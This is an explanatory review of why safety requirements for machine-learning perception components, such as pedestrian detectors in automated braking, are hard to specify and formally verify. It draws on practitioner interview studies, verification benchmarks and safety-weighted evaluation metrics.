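# Why safety requirements for machine learning components are hard to state: what practitioners report

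## What is a safety requirement, and what does formal verification need from one?

A safety requirement is a condition that a system, or one of its parts, must meet so that it does not injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers write such requirements for aircraft, cars, power plants and medical devices, and then have to show that the finished product meets them.

Many of these products now contain machine learning (ML) components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from data. To make one that finds pedestrians, engineers collect street photographs, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and run a program that adjusts a neural network until its output comes close to the marks. In interviews and surveys, engineers who build ML components report that they struggle to state what the component must do. This matters for formal verification, which is mathematical proof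 that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Few of the engineers brought up formal verification themselves, but the property to be proved has to come from the requirements they struggle to state.

### From hazard to test

Safety engineering starts with the harm a system could cause and derives requirements for its parts. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), list the usual steps. Engineers identify the hazards and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. They choose measures against them and write safety requirements, first for the whole system and then for its hardware and software. They then build the parts and test both the parts and the assembled system against these requirements.

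This process is usually drawn as a V. Engineers work down the left side, deriving requirements on parts from requirements on the whole, which is called requirements breakdown. They then work up the right side, testing each part and then each assembly. A component's specification is the written set of requirements that engineers build and check it against. Different suppliers often work at different points of the V, and Shaw (2026) notes in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that they depend on precise specifications to do so.

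*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car when its camera detects a pedestrian ahead. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects in front of the car, and a short program calculates the time to collision. When that time drops below four seconds, a pedestrian detector searches the camera image and draws a box around each person it finds. The car brakes at full power if the detector finds someone and a separate check does not reject the image as unlike the training data.

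The team found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which can kill, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which can kill too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A safety goal for such a car is a statement about harm at the level of the whole system, for instance a maximum rate at which cars of this model hit people. The next level down is the requirement that Borg and colleagues wrote for SMIRK as a whole, which is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The level below that is a requirement on the detector, which must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar puts the collision less than four seconds away. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, four seconds is about 78 metres.

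This chain works for the radar program much as it has for decades, but nobody can apply it to the detector. The radar program computes time to collision as distance divided by closing speed. An engineer can write that formula down, a programmer can turn it into a few lines of code, and a reviewer can trace each line back to the requirement it serves.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions about the world

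The reason is easier to see with a distinction that the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out in the 1990s; Zave gives their paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997) as its mature form. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. It need not mention the computer at all.
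- The environment assertion, E, describes what is true of the world anyway, whatever the computer does. In plainer words, it is a set of assumptions.
- The specification, S, describes what the computer must do at its boundary with the world, in terms of signals that it can sense or send.

The three fit together if R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the world:

E, S ⊢ R

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor where someone pressed the button. The computer cannot sense the car's position directly and can only read a sensor in the shaft and switch a motor. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that meets the specification therefore only has to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on, and the car halts a quarter of an inch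 below the floor. If the brakes wear and the car travels 12 inches instead, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers can trip.

Engineers outside this tradition use "requirement" more loosely to mean any condition on a system or one of its parts, which is the usual meaning in industry. The threefold split still matters because it shows two separate ways to fail. The component may not meet S, or it may meet S while E is false.

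On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway, killing two people, according to Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*. The aircraft had to keep reverse thrust locked until it was on the ground, which its computer judged from the wheels. According to an account on the University of Bielefeld's site, the logic required either both main wheels on the ground, or one on the ground and a wheel speed equivalent to at least 72 knots. The aircraft came in fast and touched down lightly on standing water, and the tyres slid over the surface. The University of Bielefeld's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* puts the resulting delay to the spoilers and thrust reversers at about nine seconds. The logic depended on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels are loaded or spinning once it has landed, which is true on most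 runways but was false in this case.

A requirement can also fail because its terms are unclear. Jackson asks that every basic term in a requirement come with a rule for recognising the thing it names. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed only whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve. Shaw retells a case from a chemical plant where the requirement was to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The process engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant settings such as the position of the catalyst valve, which the computer had just opened. The computer therefore left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

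For the emergency brake, the requirement is about people, cars and collisions, but the specification can mention only the pixel values, radar readings and brake signal that cross the boundary. The assumptions therefore have to connect the two, for example by stating what pattern the pixels form whenever a pedestrian is ahead. The specification could then require the computer to brake when that pattern appears, but no one knows how to write out the pattern. The National Academies raise the same difficulty when they ask how one would specify that there is a car in an image. Even "pedestrian" needs a recognition rule. Borg and colleagues limited theirs to people who are upright, so SMIRK's detector does not have to find a person who has fallen in the road.

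### Behaviour from examples

Machine learning gets round the missing pattern by using examples in place of a rule. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, describe the change as one from coding to training: the developer supplies data and a measure of success, and the training program produces the behaviour. In the most common kind, supervised learning, each example is an input x with the right answer y attached. For the detector, x is an image and y is the set of boxes that people drew on it. Training searches for a network h that makes the average error over all m examples small:

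(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that the loss, L, usually measures how far the network's prediction is from the label, and has no term for injury or loss of life. An image of a pedestrian on the pavement can count as much toward the loss as one of a pedestrian in front of the car.

Training examples do part of what a specification does elsewhere. The National Academies say that the data specify the correct functioning of an ML component, but that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image, let alone every image combined with every radar or laser reading. Between the examples, safety rests on the hope that the network behaves smoothly, so that an image halfway between two training images gets an answer halfway between their labels, but some learning methods do not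 behave that way.

According to Shaw, the safety engineer Philip Koopman concludes that machine learning breaks the V because it is probabilistic, whereas the V requires rigour. It seems fair to qualify this, since a trained detector with fixed weights is a mathematical function and can be made to return the same boxes each time for the same image. The reason for believing that the boxes are right is probabilistic. It is a record of how often the detector was right on similar images, whereas the reason for trusting the radar program is an argument from its formula.

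### Precision, recall and accuracy

Such records are counts. In an invented example, testers show a detector 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a pedestrian, and check only whether it reports a pedestrian in each.

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 90 true positives | 30 false positives |
| Detector reports nothing | 10 false negatives | 870 true negatives |

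Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are correct, here 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. For the emergency brake, low recall means missed pedestrians, and low precision means braking when no pedestrian is there.

Accuracy is the easiest of the three to misread. A detector that never reported anything would be 90% accurate on these images but miss every person. Vogelsang and Borg interviewed a data scientist who gave the same warning about a program that looks for errors in a dataset. If 10% of the entries are wrong, a program that always answers "no error" is 90% accurate.

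For detectors that draw boxes, true negatives have no natural count, because an image has no fixed number of places where a box could have gone and rightly did not. Borg and colleagues therefore limited false positives per image, rather than the share of empty places where the detector wrongly reported a pedestrian. Yet their specification also requires 93% "accuracy" on pedestrians within 80 metres, and readers have to look elsewhere for what that word measures. A required average score over a set of test images is a performance target, whereas a safety property is a claim that a component or system never does a stated dangerous thing under stated conditions.

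### What a verifier needs

Formal verification deals in statements with "never" and "always" in them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, give the classic arrangement. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers yes or no. With a "no" it usually supplies a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. For a system with an ML component, four things have to be on the table:

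- **A model of the component.** For a neural network this is the trained network itself, with its layers and weights. It is exact, and the engineers already have it.
- **A set of inputs.** The proof covers everything in the set and nothing outside it, so someone has to describe the set in terms of the numbers that enter the network.
- **A property of the outputs.** This must be precise enough for a program to decide whether a given output satisfies it.
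- **A model of the surroundings,** if the claim is about a system acting in the world. For the emergency brake, that means how cars and people move, how quickly the brakes bite, and how a street scene becomes an image.

The first three are enough for a claim about the component alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of the questions set for competing verification tools: a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. One long-standing set of questions concerns ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, all physical quantities that describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can define a dangerous situation by giving a lower and an upper bound for each input,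 and can specify which advice the network must not give.

The numbers in a camera image can't be used this way, because each means little by itself. The same competition includes a cut-down object detector that takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. The property to be proved is that, after any change to the pixels of a particular image within a small bound, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. Engineers call this local robustness. It is a real but modest safety property, and a tool can prove it without anyone having defined the object. But a proof about one photograph of a pedestrian covers only slightly altered versions of that photograph. It does not cover the same pedestrian a step further to the left, unless the change in pixels falls within the bound.

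Claims about the world also need the fourth item. Another set of questions in the competition covers nine control tasks, each with two to six quantities to track. Their designers built the equations of motion and the control rule into the network file so that a tool can check whether the system stays safe from every allowed state. City traffic is much harder to describe this way. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter for a car in rush hour, and they warn that a model loose enough to allow for everything would give engineers an overwhelming number of false alarms.

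They suggested specifying the car's behaviour instead of the detector's. They argued that it should be straightforward to state that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves, without mentioning pixels or bounding boxes. This avoids having to write the hardest property, but the verifier still needs a model of the surroundings good enough to predict which images the camera will produce when someone steps off the kerb.

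## Who was interviewed, and how much can the studies show?

Between 2019 and 2026, researchers published at least seven papers in which engineers describe how they specify ML components and what they find difficult. Six are based on interviews and one on a questionnaire. Two of those six use the same interviews, so the seven papers cover six groups of people.

### The main studies

Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each, in the earliest and smallest of the studies. Two worked in research and one in finance. The fourth had more than twenty years' experience and worked on data-driven systems for cars. Vogelsang and Borg present the interviews as a first step, and interviews with four people can do little more than suggest questions for larger studies.

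*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. The researchers recruited mostly outside the largest technology firms, and 17 of the organisations were outside North America. About half the interviewees had ML jobs, and nine were software engineers. Most of the products were ordinary software, such as chatbots, fraud detection and food recommendation. Two organisations were working on autonomous cars. At half the organisations, including these two, the researchers interviewed only one person, so they heard only one side of any disagreement between teams.

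*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) focused on safety-critical work. A runtime monitor is a separate check on a model's inputs or outputs while the system runs. The team interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight came from five companies: a telecommunications firm, a carmaker, a developer of automated driving, a maker of industrial cameras and a firm that optimises deep learning for connected devices. The other two were university researchers who had worked with ML in industry. The team sorted 194 statements into 17 challenges in six groups.

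In 2024 the team published an extended version with recommendations. Six people at a meeting of another research project rated these from 1 to 5. Of the 30 ratings, 23 were "agree" or "strongly agree" and one was "disagree". The ratings mildly support the recommendations, but they provide little evidence about how common the challenges are.

Two papers draw on the same 19 interviewees to study automotive perception software, which interprets camera, radar and laser readings. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses what they said about requirements, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) analyses what they said about data, annotation and dealings between companies. The interviewees came from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, and the researchers met them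 in seven sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. The researchers call these group interviews, although two sessions had a single interviewee.

Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) report the questionnaire in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*. They collected 188 complete responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022. They surveyed whoever they could reach, and 72 of the 175 respondents who gave a country were in Brazil. Most respondents worked on systems for banking, healthcare, logistics or sales.

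Saeeda and Abraham (2026) conducted the most recent interviews, reported in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They spoke to 16 people for about an hour each between March and June 2025 about "requirements debt", the backlog of incomplete, ambiguous or outdated requirements that a project builds up.

Saeeda and Abraham say their interviewees came from 13 companies and three research institutes, but their table of interviewees names only 11 companies. Volvo appears twice, as does Zenseact, which develops driving software. The total would be 12 if one Volvo interviewee worked for the carmaker and the other for the separate truck maker of the same name. Thirteen interviewees worked in industry, so someone probably counted people as companies. The text also mentions a single OEM (original equipment manufacturer, here a carmaker), although Polestar, Scania and Volvo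 all make vehicles. These slips don't affect what the interviewees said, but the sample is a little narrower than the abstract suggests.

| Study | People | Organisations | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogelsang and Borg | 4 data scientists | Not named | Research, cars, finance |
| Nahar, Lewis and colleagues | 45 | 28 | Mostly ordinary software |
| Heyn, Knauss and colleagues | 10 | 5 companies, plus 2 academics | Safety-critical systems |
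| Habibullah and colleagues | 19, in 7 sessions | 5 companies | Car perception |
| Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues | The same 19 | The same 5 companies | Car perception |
| Kalinowski and colleagues | 188 questionnaires | 25 countries | Mostly business and healthcare |
| Saeeda and Abraham | 16 | 11 companies, 3 research institutes | Car perception |

### From transcripts to themes

The interviewers in these studies worked from a list of open questions and followed up on answers that seemed interesting. They then analysed the transcripts by thematic coding, attaching short labels, called codes, to passages and grouping related codes into themes. For example, if an engineer said that nobody could tell her how much night-time footage to collect, a researcher might label the passage "no target for night images", group it with similar remarks about rain and snow, and call the theme "unclear data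 variety". Researchers take some codes from the research questions and create others as they read the transcripts.

Another researcher could sort the same passages differently, so most teams have at least two people sort them. Saeeda and Abraham report that their two coders reached a kappa of 0.8, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues gave the second round of coding to the two researchers who had not done the first, and also took the themes back to interviewees. These checks make it less likely that a theme reflects only one researcher's reading.

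In the results reported by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, seven of the 15 quotations come from one person, identified as F, a developer and test engineer for automated driving. F may well be typical, but readers who remember the study by its quotations will rely heavily on one person's account.

Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which further interviews produce few new codes. Habibullah and colleagues report reaching it after five of their seven sessions. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), another interview study, puts saturation at about eight interviews and cites earlier research that found 6 to 12 to be typical for people in similar organisations. The similarity matters because engineers in one industry who answer the same questions will start repeating each other fairly soon, and their answers don't show what an aircraft engineer would have added.

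Small samples can also miss problems. If one engineer in ten has a certain problem, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten randomly chosen engineers has it.

### What "five interviewees said" can support

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues report that five of their ten interviewees found current safety standards unsuitable as guidance for developing ML models. The interviews show that some practitioners hold this opinion and how they arrived at it, but not that half the industry agrees. The other five may have disagreed or may not have discussed it. Even if the ten were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 19% and 81%. The sample was not random, because the companies proposed the interviewees from a list of roles the researchers supplied. The published tables also do not link interviewees to companies, so nobody outside the team can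 tell how many workplaces the five came from.

The percentages that Habibullah and colleagues report are less reliable than they look. In their study, 37% of participants (seven of 19), in 57% of interviews (four sessions), discussed traceability, the ability to link each requirement to the parts and data that serve it. The participants' answers are not independent, because people in a group prompt one another or keep quiet when a colleague has already made the point. The people who discussed traceability also did not necessarily complain about it.

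The interview questions also affect such counts. Habibullah and colleagues showed interviewees a diagram that ran from data collection to the quality of the finished function, and asked how requirements at one end relate to requirements at the other. Given that question, it is not surprising that requirements breakdown came up in all seven sessions. Saeeda and Abraham asked about evolving requirements, and their interviewees talked a great deal about requirements changing. They reply that interviewees went beyond the questions by describing specific failures, such as postponed validation and gaps in documentation. This is a fair defence of the accounts, but it does not show how often requirements change. Several of the studies asked directly about challenges, and none of the studies can show how often specification goes well.

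A survey should do better on frequency, and Kalinowski and colleagues do have the numbers to attempt it. But they publish intervals of about ±0.3 percentage points for questions with around 170 answers. The usual margin for a share near one half, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 170) ≈ 0.075

or ±7.5 percentage points, some 25 times wider. Even the wider margin assumes a random sample, which this was not. Their percentages are useful for telling common problems from rare ones among the people who answered, and differences of a few points mean nothing.

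### How independent the studies are

Both papers on car perception draw on the same 19 interviewees, as Habibullah and colleagues disclose in a footnote, so a complaint that appears in both has not been independently confirmed. The papers differ on who attended the workshop where the researchers checked their findings. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues count 25 participants, five of them interviewees, whereas Habibullah and colleagues count roughly 20, many of them interviewees. If the first count is right, about 20 new people looked at the findings, but if the second is right, the researchers were largely asking the interviewees again. Participants also voted on which topics mattered most, but the vote on data drew only 46 votes, so the winning topic's 13% amounts to six votes.

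The researchers overlap as well. Hans-Martin Heyn and Eric Knauss, both at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, co-wrote all three 2023 papers. Saeeda and Abraham also work at Chalmers. Markus Borg, who led the work on the SMIRK emergency brake, co-wrote the 2019 interview study and both papers on the 19 people. Three of Habibullah's co-authors worked at Zenseact or Kognic, an annotation company, and three of Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees came from the same two companies.

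A European research project, VEDLIoT, funded the ten interviews by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, and both of the academics they interviewed took part in the project. So did all 13 members of the group that reviewed the themes, three of whom had also been interviewed. None of this is improper, and researchers with local contacts probably get franker answers than strangers would. But people who work on the same projects come to share a vocabulary and a view of the problems, and another team might have asked different questions.

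Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues argue that the Swedish car industry is representative because its companies either belong to international groups, such as Geely and Volkswagen, or are large international companies themselves. The argument is reasonable for carmakers that buy sensors, software and annotation from outside suppliers. It is weaker for a company that produces all of these itself, since many of the reported difficulties arise when one company has to explain its needs to another.

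The two broad studies are more independent. Nahar and Lewis worked at Carnegie Mellon University with a colleague there and another in Toronto, and Kalinowski and colleagues are an international team with many respondents in Brazil. When data scientists at a food-recommendation company and engineers at a Swedish carmaker describe the same problem, that is good evidence that it comes with machine learning in general. But most participants in the broad studies did not build safety-critical systems, so these studies cannot confirm complaints specific to safety, such as those about standards. The evidence for those complaints comes largely from the Gothenburg network.

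In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 papers that together report 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses. They warn that some people may have taken part in several studies, so these totals may count them more than once. They also counted how many papers mention each challenge, and they think frequent mentions can, with care, be read as a sign that a challenge is common. Their search ended in 2022, so the review does not cover the studies of car perception from 2023 onwards. All four researchers behind the study of 28 organisations also worked on the review, so it is useful as an overview of the field but is not an independent check on their earlier findings.

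Interviews and surveys are only part of the published research on the subject. Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, found 126 papers on requirements for AI up to July 2023, many of which propose methods.

### Who is missing

The five separate groups of interviewees total 94 people, if nobody took part twice. Three interviewees have a listed role or field that mentions safety: a functional safety manager, an academic who works on functional safety and a system safety engineer. Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with hazards from malfunctions. One interviewee is a compliance officer and two are requirements engineers, as were two of the 177 survey respondents who gave their role. None of the interview studies lists a regulator or a specialist in formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind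 formal verification.

Most of these accounts therefore come from people who build or manage ML components, rather than from people who have to argue that the finished product is safe. A developer can reliably report that nobody gave him a usable requirement, but he may not know whether a safety engineer in another department had written one. The interviewees also said almost nothing about formal verification, but this is weak evidence either way, since few of them had jobs in which they would use it.

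The range of industries is narrow too. The participant lists include no aircraft makers. One of Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees worked for Wabtec, which makes rail equipment, but they classify it as an automotive company. The medical examples are mainly software, such as a system that identifies medicines from a photograph of a prescription and an early-warning system for dengue fever. Aviation, rail and medical devices have their own approval rules, and engineers there may specify learned components earlier or in more detail than carmakers do, but interviews from the car industry can't show whether this is so.

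One set of interviews fills a small part of the gap. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports 19 interviews, 14 at six companies and five at four research institutes. The interviewees included people who develop safety standards and a specialist in verification and validation at a carmaker, a job that usually involves far more testing than proof. The researchers heard nothing new after the fifteenth interview. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), also about annotation, describes a sample with the same make-up, so the two papers very probably share their interviewees, as the two papers on car perception do. Annotation is only one of the things a specification for an ML component has to cover.

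## Why do teams set performance targets where a safety property is wanted?

Engineers in these studies usually describe what a customer or manager wanted from an ML component as a score. "I consider predictive power as functional requirement," one data scientist told Vogelsang and Borg. A functional requirement normally states what a product does, such as braking for pedestrians, and separate requirements cover how quickly or reliably it does so. The data scientist treated a learned component's score as its function. Seven years later, Saeeda and Abraham also list accuracy thresholds among the functional requirements for car perception.

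Nahar and Lewis found much the same outside the car industry. The requirements that reached model-building teams rarely went beyond accuracy and data security. Three participants had received a limit on response time and two had received a fairness requirement, but nobody mentioned a requirement that the model explain its outputs.

An interviewee in the car industry told Habibullah and colleagues that precise specifications for every driving function are hard to write, and that teams instead use high-level metrics for things like safety and comfort. Another asked what counts as success in functional safety, and whether a model is good enough if it recognises 99% of the objects, or if its recall is 100% but its precision is only 50%.

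Nobody can answer these questions from the percentages alone. A detector with full recall and 50% precision reports one false detection for every real pedestrian. That may be tolerable if each detection only turns on a warning light, but not if it makes the car brake at full power, as it does in SMIRK. The interviewees could not say what figures their companies use, because these are confidential.

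### Misread scores and demands for perfection

The data scientist who treated predictive power as the function also said that customers don't understand the measures. A score means little to someone who doesn't know how often the thing the model looks for occurs. The program that is 90% accurate because it never reports an error is useless but looks good. He gave an example of a good model that looks poor. Women aged 20 to 40 make up 15% of a population, and 60% of the people a model picks out belong to that group. 60% may look bad to a customer, but random picks would be right only 15% of the time, so the model is right four times as often as chance. Data scientists call this ratio lift. He preferred it to precision because most people don't realise that precision depends on how common the group is.

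The same effect can cause problems in a contract for a pedestrian detector. The invented detector described earlier had 75% precision on test images, one in ten of which showed a pedestrian. On a country road, perhaps one image in a hundred does. The unchanged detector, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would then find 9 of the 10 pedestrians in 1,000 images and raise 33 false alarms on the other 990, so its precision would fall to about 21%.

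Customers and managers also ask for perfection. A member of one model team told Nahar and Lewis that the project manager wanted to claim the product had no false positives, "and I was like, that's not gonna work." Ten of their interviewees said they had to teach clients what ML can do.

Taken literally, the manager's demand for no false positives is easy to meet, because a detector that never reports anything has none. Similarly, a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image never misses one. Nobody knows how to rule out both errors at once, yet safety engineers write requirements that demand it. SMIRK, for example, must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which forbids every miss and every false alarm.

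An interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study described clients who send very well written requirements, with the precision or accuracy they want, and then supply data that make those figures basically unreachable. One reason, according to an earlier Japanese survey quoted by Vogelsang and Borg, is that developers can't estimate what accuracy they will achieve before they build the model, so a customer who has to name a figure at the start of a project is guessing.

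### Where safety ranks in the survey

*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, by Kalinowski and colleagues, reports which quality requirements practitioners said play a major role in their projects. Data quality came first, at about 70%, followed by model reliability (43%), system performance (41%) and model explainability (38%). The paper gives no percentage for system safety, but its chart ranks safety 14th of 16 qualities, just above the 10.6% who said their projects considered no such requirements.

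Most respondents did not build safety-critical systems, and a team that predicts loan defaults has little reason to rank physical safety highly, so the ranking doesn't show that carmakers neglect safety. It does suggest that most people who specify ML components learn to do so on products where an average score is a sensible goal, because errors do little harm and are about equally serious. If a shop recommends the wrong product to one customer in a hundred, it matters little which customer it is.

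When the survey also asked what is hardest about defining requirements, respondents most often chose managing customer expectations (67%). About a third chose selecting metrics, according to an earlier report on the same answers, *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves et al., 2023).

### Why an average score is not a safety property

Suppose that a test set contains m pedestrians, and let e be 1 for a pedestrian whom the detector misses and 0 for one it finds. A target of 99% recall then says

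(1/m) × [e(x₁) + … + e(xₘ)] ≤ 0.01

A safety property has a different form:

e(x) = 0 for every x in S

Here S is a set of situations that someone has described, such as every upright pedestrian within 24 metres of the car. The target limits a total but doesn't specify which pedestrians make it up.

Two hypothetical detectors could each miss 100 of the same 10,000 pedestrians, and so have the same 99% recall, even if one missed only people more than 60 metres away and the other missed only people within 24 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 70 km/h when braking hard at 8 m/s².

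After missing someone at 60 metres, a car with detector A still has almost two seconds before it must brake, and its camera takes many more images in that time. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, but braking hard would cut the impact speed from 70 to about 42 km/h. A car with detector B doesn't brake if the detector misses the child. Both detectors meet a specification that requires only 99% recall.

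The comparison also depends on the rest of the car. If detector B finds a person at 50 metres and the car starts braking then, missing that person at 20 metres does no harm. Someone must separately work out from the car's safety goal which misses matter.

A score also depends on the test images. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center, sets out why. Because a trained network is either right or wrong on any given input, probability enters only through how often each input occurs:

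P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of e(x) × P(x)

Changing the input distribution, P(x), changes the failure rate even if the network stays the same. For example, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night would miss about 2% overall on a test set where 5% of the pedestrians appear at night. In a northern winter, when half of the pedestrians may be in the dark, it would miss 10.5%.

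Good results in one setting have misled engineers even when no machine learning was involved. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* how Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8 and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

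Kroll and colleagues extend the argument beyond performance targets to robustness. (The AUC in their title, the area under the curve, is a common score for classifiers.) They hold that good scores and robustness to small changes in the input are both properties of a component. Such properties are necessary but do not establish safety, because accidents also happen when every component meets its specification, as in the Airbus accident at Warsaw. If they are right, replacing a target with a proven property of the detector would remove only part of the problem. This is a fair warning against expecting too much of formal verification, but it is not a reason to prefer a target for the average score.

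### The case for targets

Targets have advantages. A customer and a supplier can settle whether a model meets one by counting errors on an agreed set of images. Vogelsang and Borg point out that a team can check performance on the data it has as soon as training ends, but can only hope for good performance in use until the product is running. They also cite the advice of Andrew Ng, a prominent ML researcher, to judge a project's models by a single number, which makes progress easier to measure.

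Numerical limits on failure are also ordinary safety requirements in other fields. Pai explains that aircraft engineers set a maximum probability of failure for hardware, and set it lower when the consequences would be worse. For software, aviation guidelines instead prescribe how rigorously a team must develop it, on the view that software errors are mistakes to find and correct. A learned component fits neither approach well, because it fails on the same inputs every time, as software does, but has no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find. A failure rate over the inputs the component will receive is often the best description available, and Pai expects regulators to require one for ML components in aircraft.

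The third argument is that nobody can comply with a ban on all errors. If every available detector misses somebody, a requirement never to miss anyone rules them all out and doesn't help a team choose between them.

These are good arguments for using numbers, but not for weighting every error equally. Teams probably weight errors equally by default, because training already minimises an average error and public benchmarks report averages. Vogelsang and Borg recommend asking early whether false positives and false negatives are equally bad. For a car, teams could also ask whether missing an object at 60 metres is as bad as missing one at 15.

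### Scores that weight errors by danger

Researchers have been building scores that account for this since at least 2020. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk et al., 2020) treated an object as critical if it was closer to the car than a calculated safe distance. Several newer scores appeared in 2025 and 2026.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure how hard a car would have to brake because of an error. For an object that keeps a constant speed, the deceleration needed to avoid it is

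a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the object, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. If a car approaches a stationary object at 10 m/s, it needs to brake at about 1.1 m/s² from 50 metres away but at 7.1 m/s² from 10 metres. On their scale, anything below 2 is safe and anything above 6 is an emergency. Recall counts the two misses equally.

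For a missed object, they record the hardest braking it would have demanded at any moment. For a phantom, they add up the speed the car would lose for as long as the phantom lasts. One phantom persisted for 19 seconds and would have cost the car 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. They applied both measures to three detection systems, with these results for cars in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives:

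| System | Missed cars | Total braking demand from misses (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Total speed lost to phantoms (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced about 11% more phantom objects than AB3DMOT, but the car would have lost a third less speed with it because its phantoms required less braking overall. The two systems' order reversed on a second dataset, so weighted scores also depend on the test data.

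Across both datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for being critical. But many of the errors above the thresholds are also harmless, because the calculation tests only whether two vehicles could physically collide and ignores lanes and road boundaries. In nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the detecting vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues conclude that their scores are useful for finding errors worth a closer look but are not suitable for safety certification.

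Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, also consider how badly a collision would hurt someone. They multiply a score for how imminent a collision is by a score for its likely severity, taken from statistical models of real accidents. The most serious missed object then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the next most serious four times as much. In one scene, a car approaching a junction fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left, which then hits it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the car detects most of the other objects, but the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicles get closer.

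Gamerdinger and colleagues chose this scene because it makes the point clearly, and they used a statistical model of a sensor instead of a real detector. They report that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios, so it is uncertain how often a real detector with a good F1 score would do badly on their own score. They also say that their score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the weighting matters. The researchers compared detectors' scores with how often a simulated car using each detector crashed. The correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision, a standard benchmark score, and 0.93 for a score that penalises a detector for placing objects too far away or failing to cover them fully. Squaring these correlations shows that the standard score accounts for about half of the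 variation in crash rates and the weighted score for 86%. The same researchers designed the weighted score, so a test by another team would be useful.

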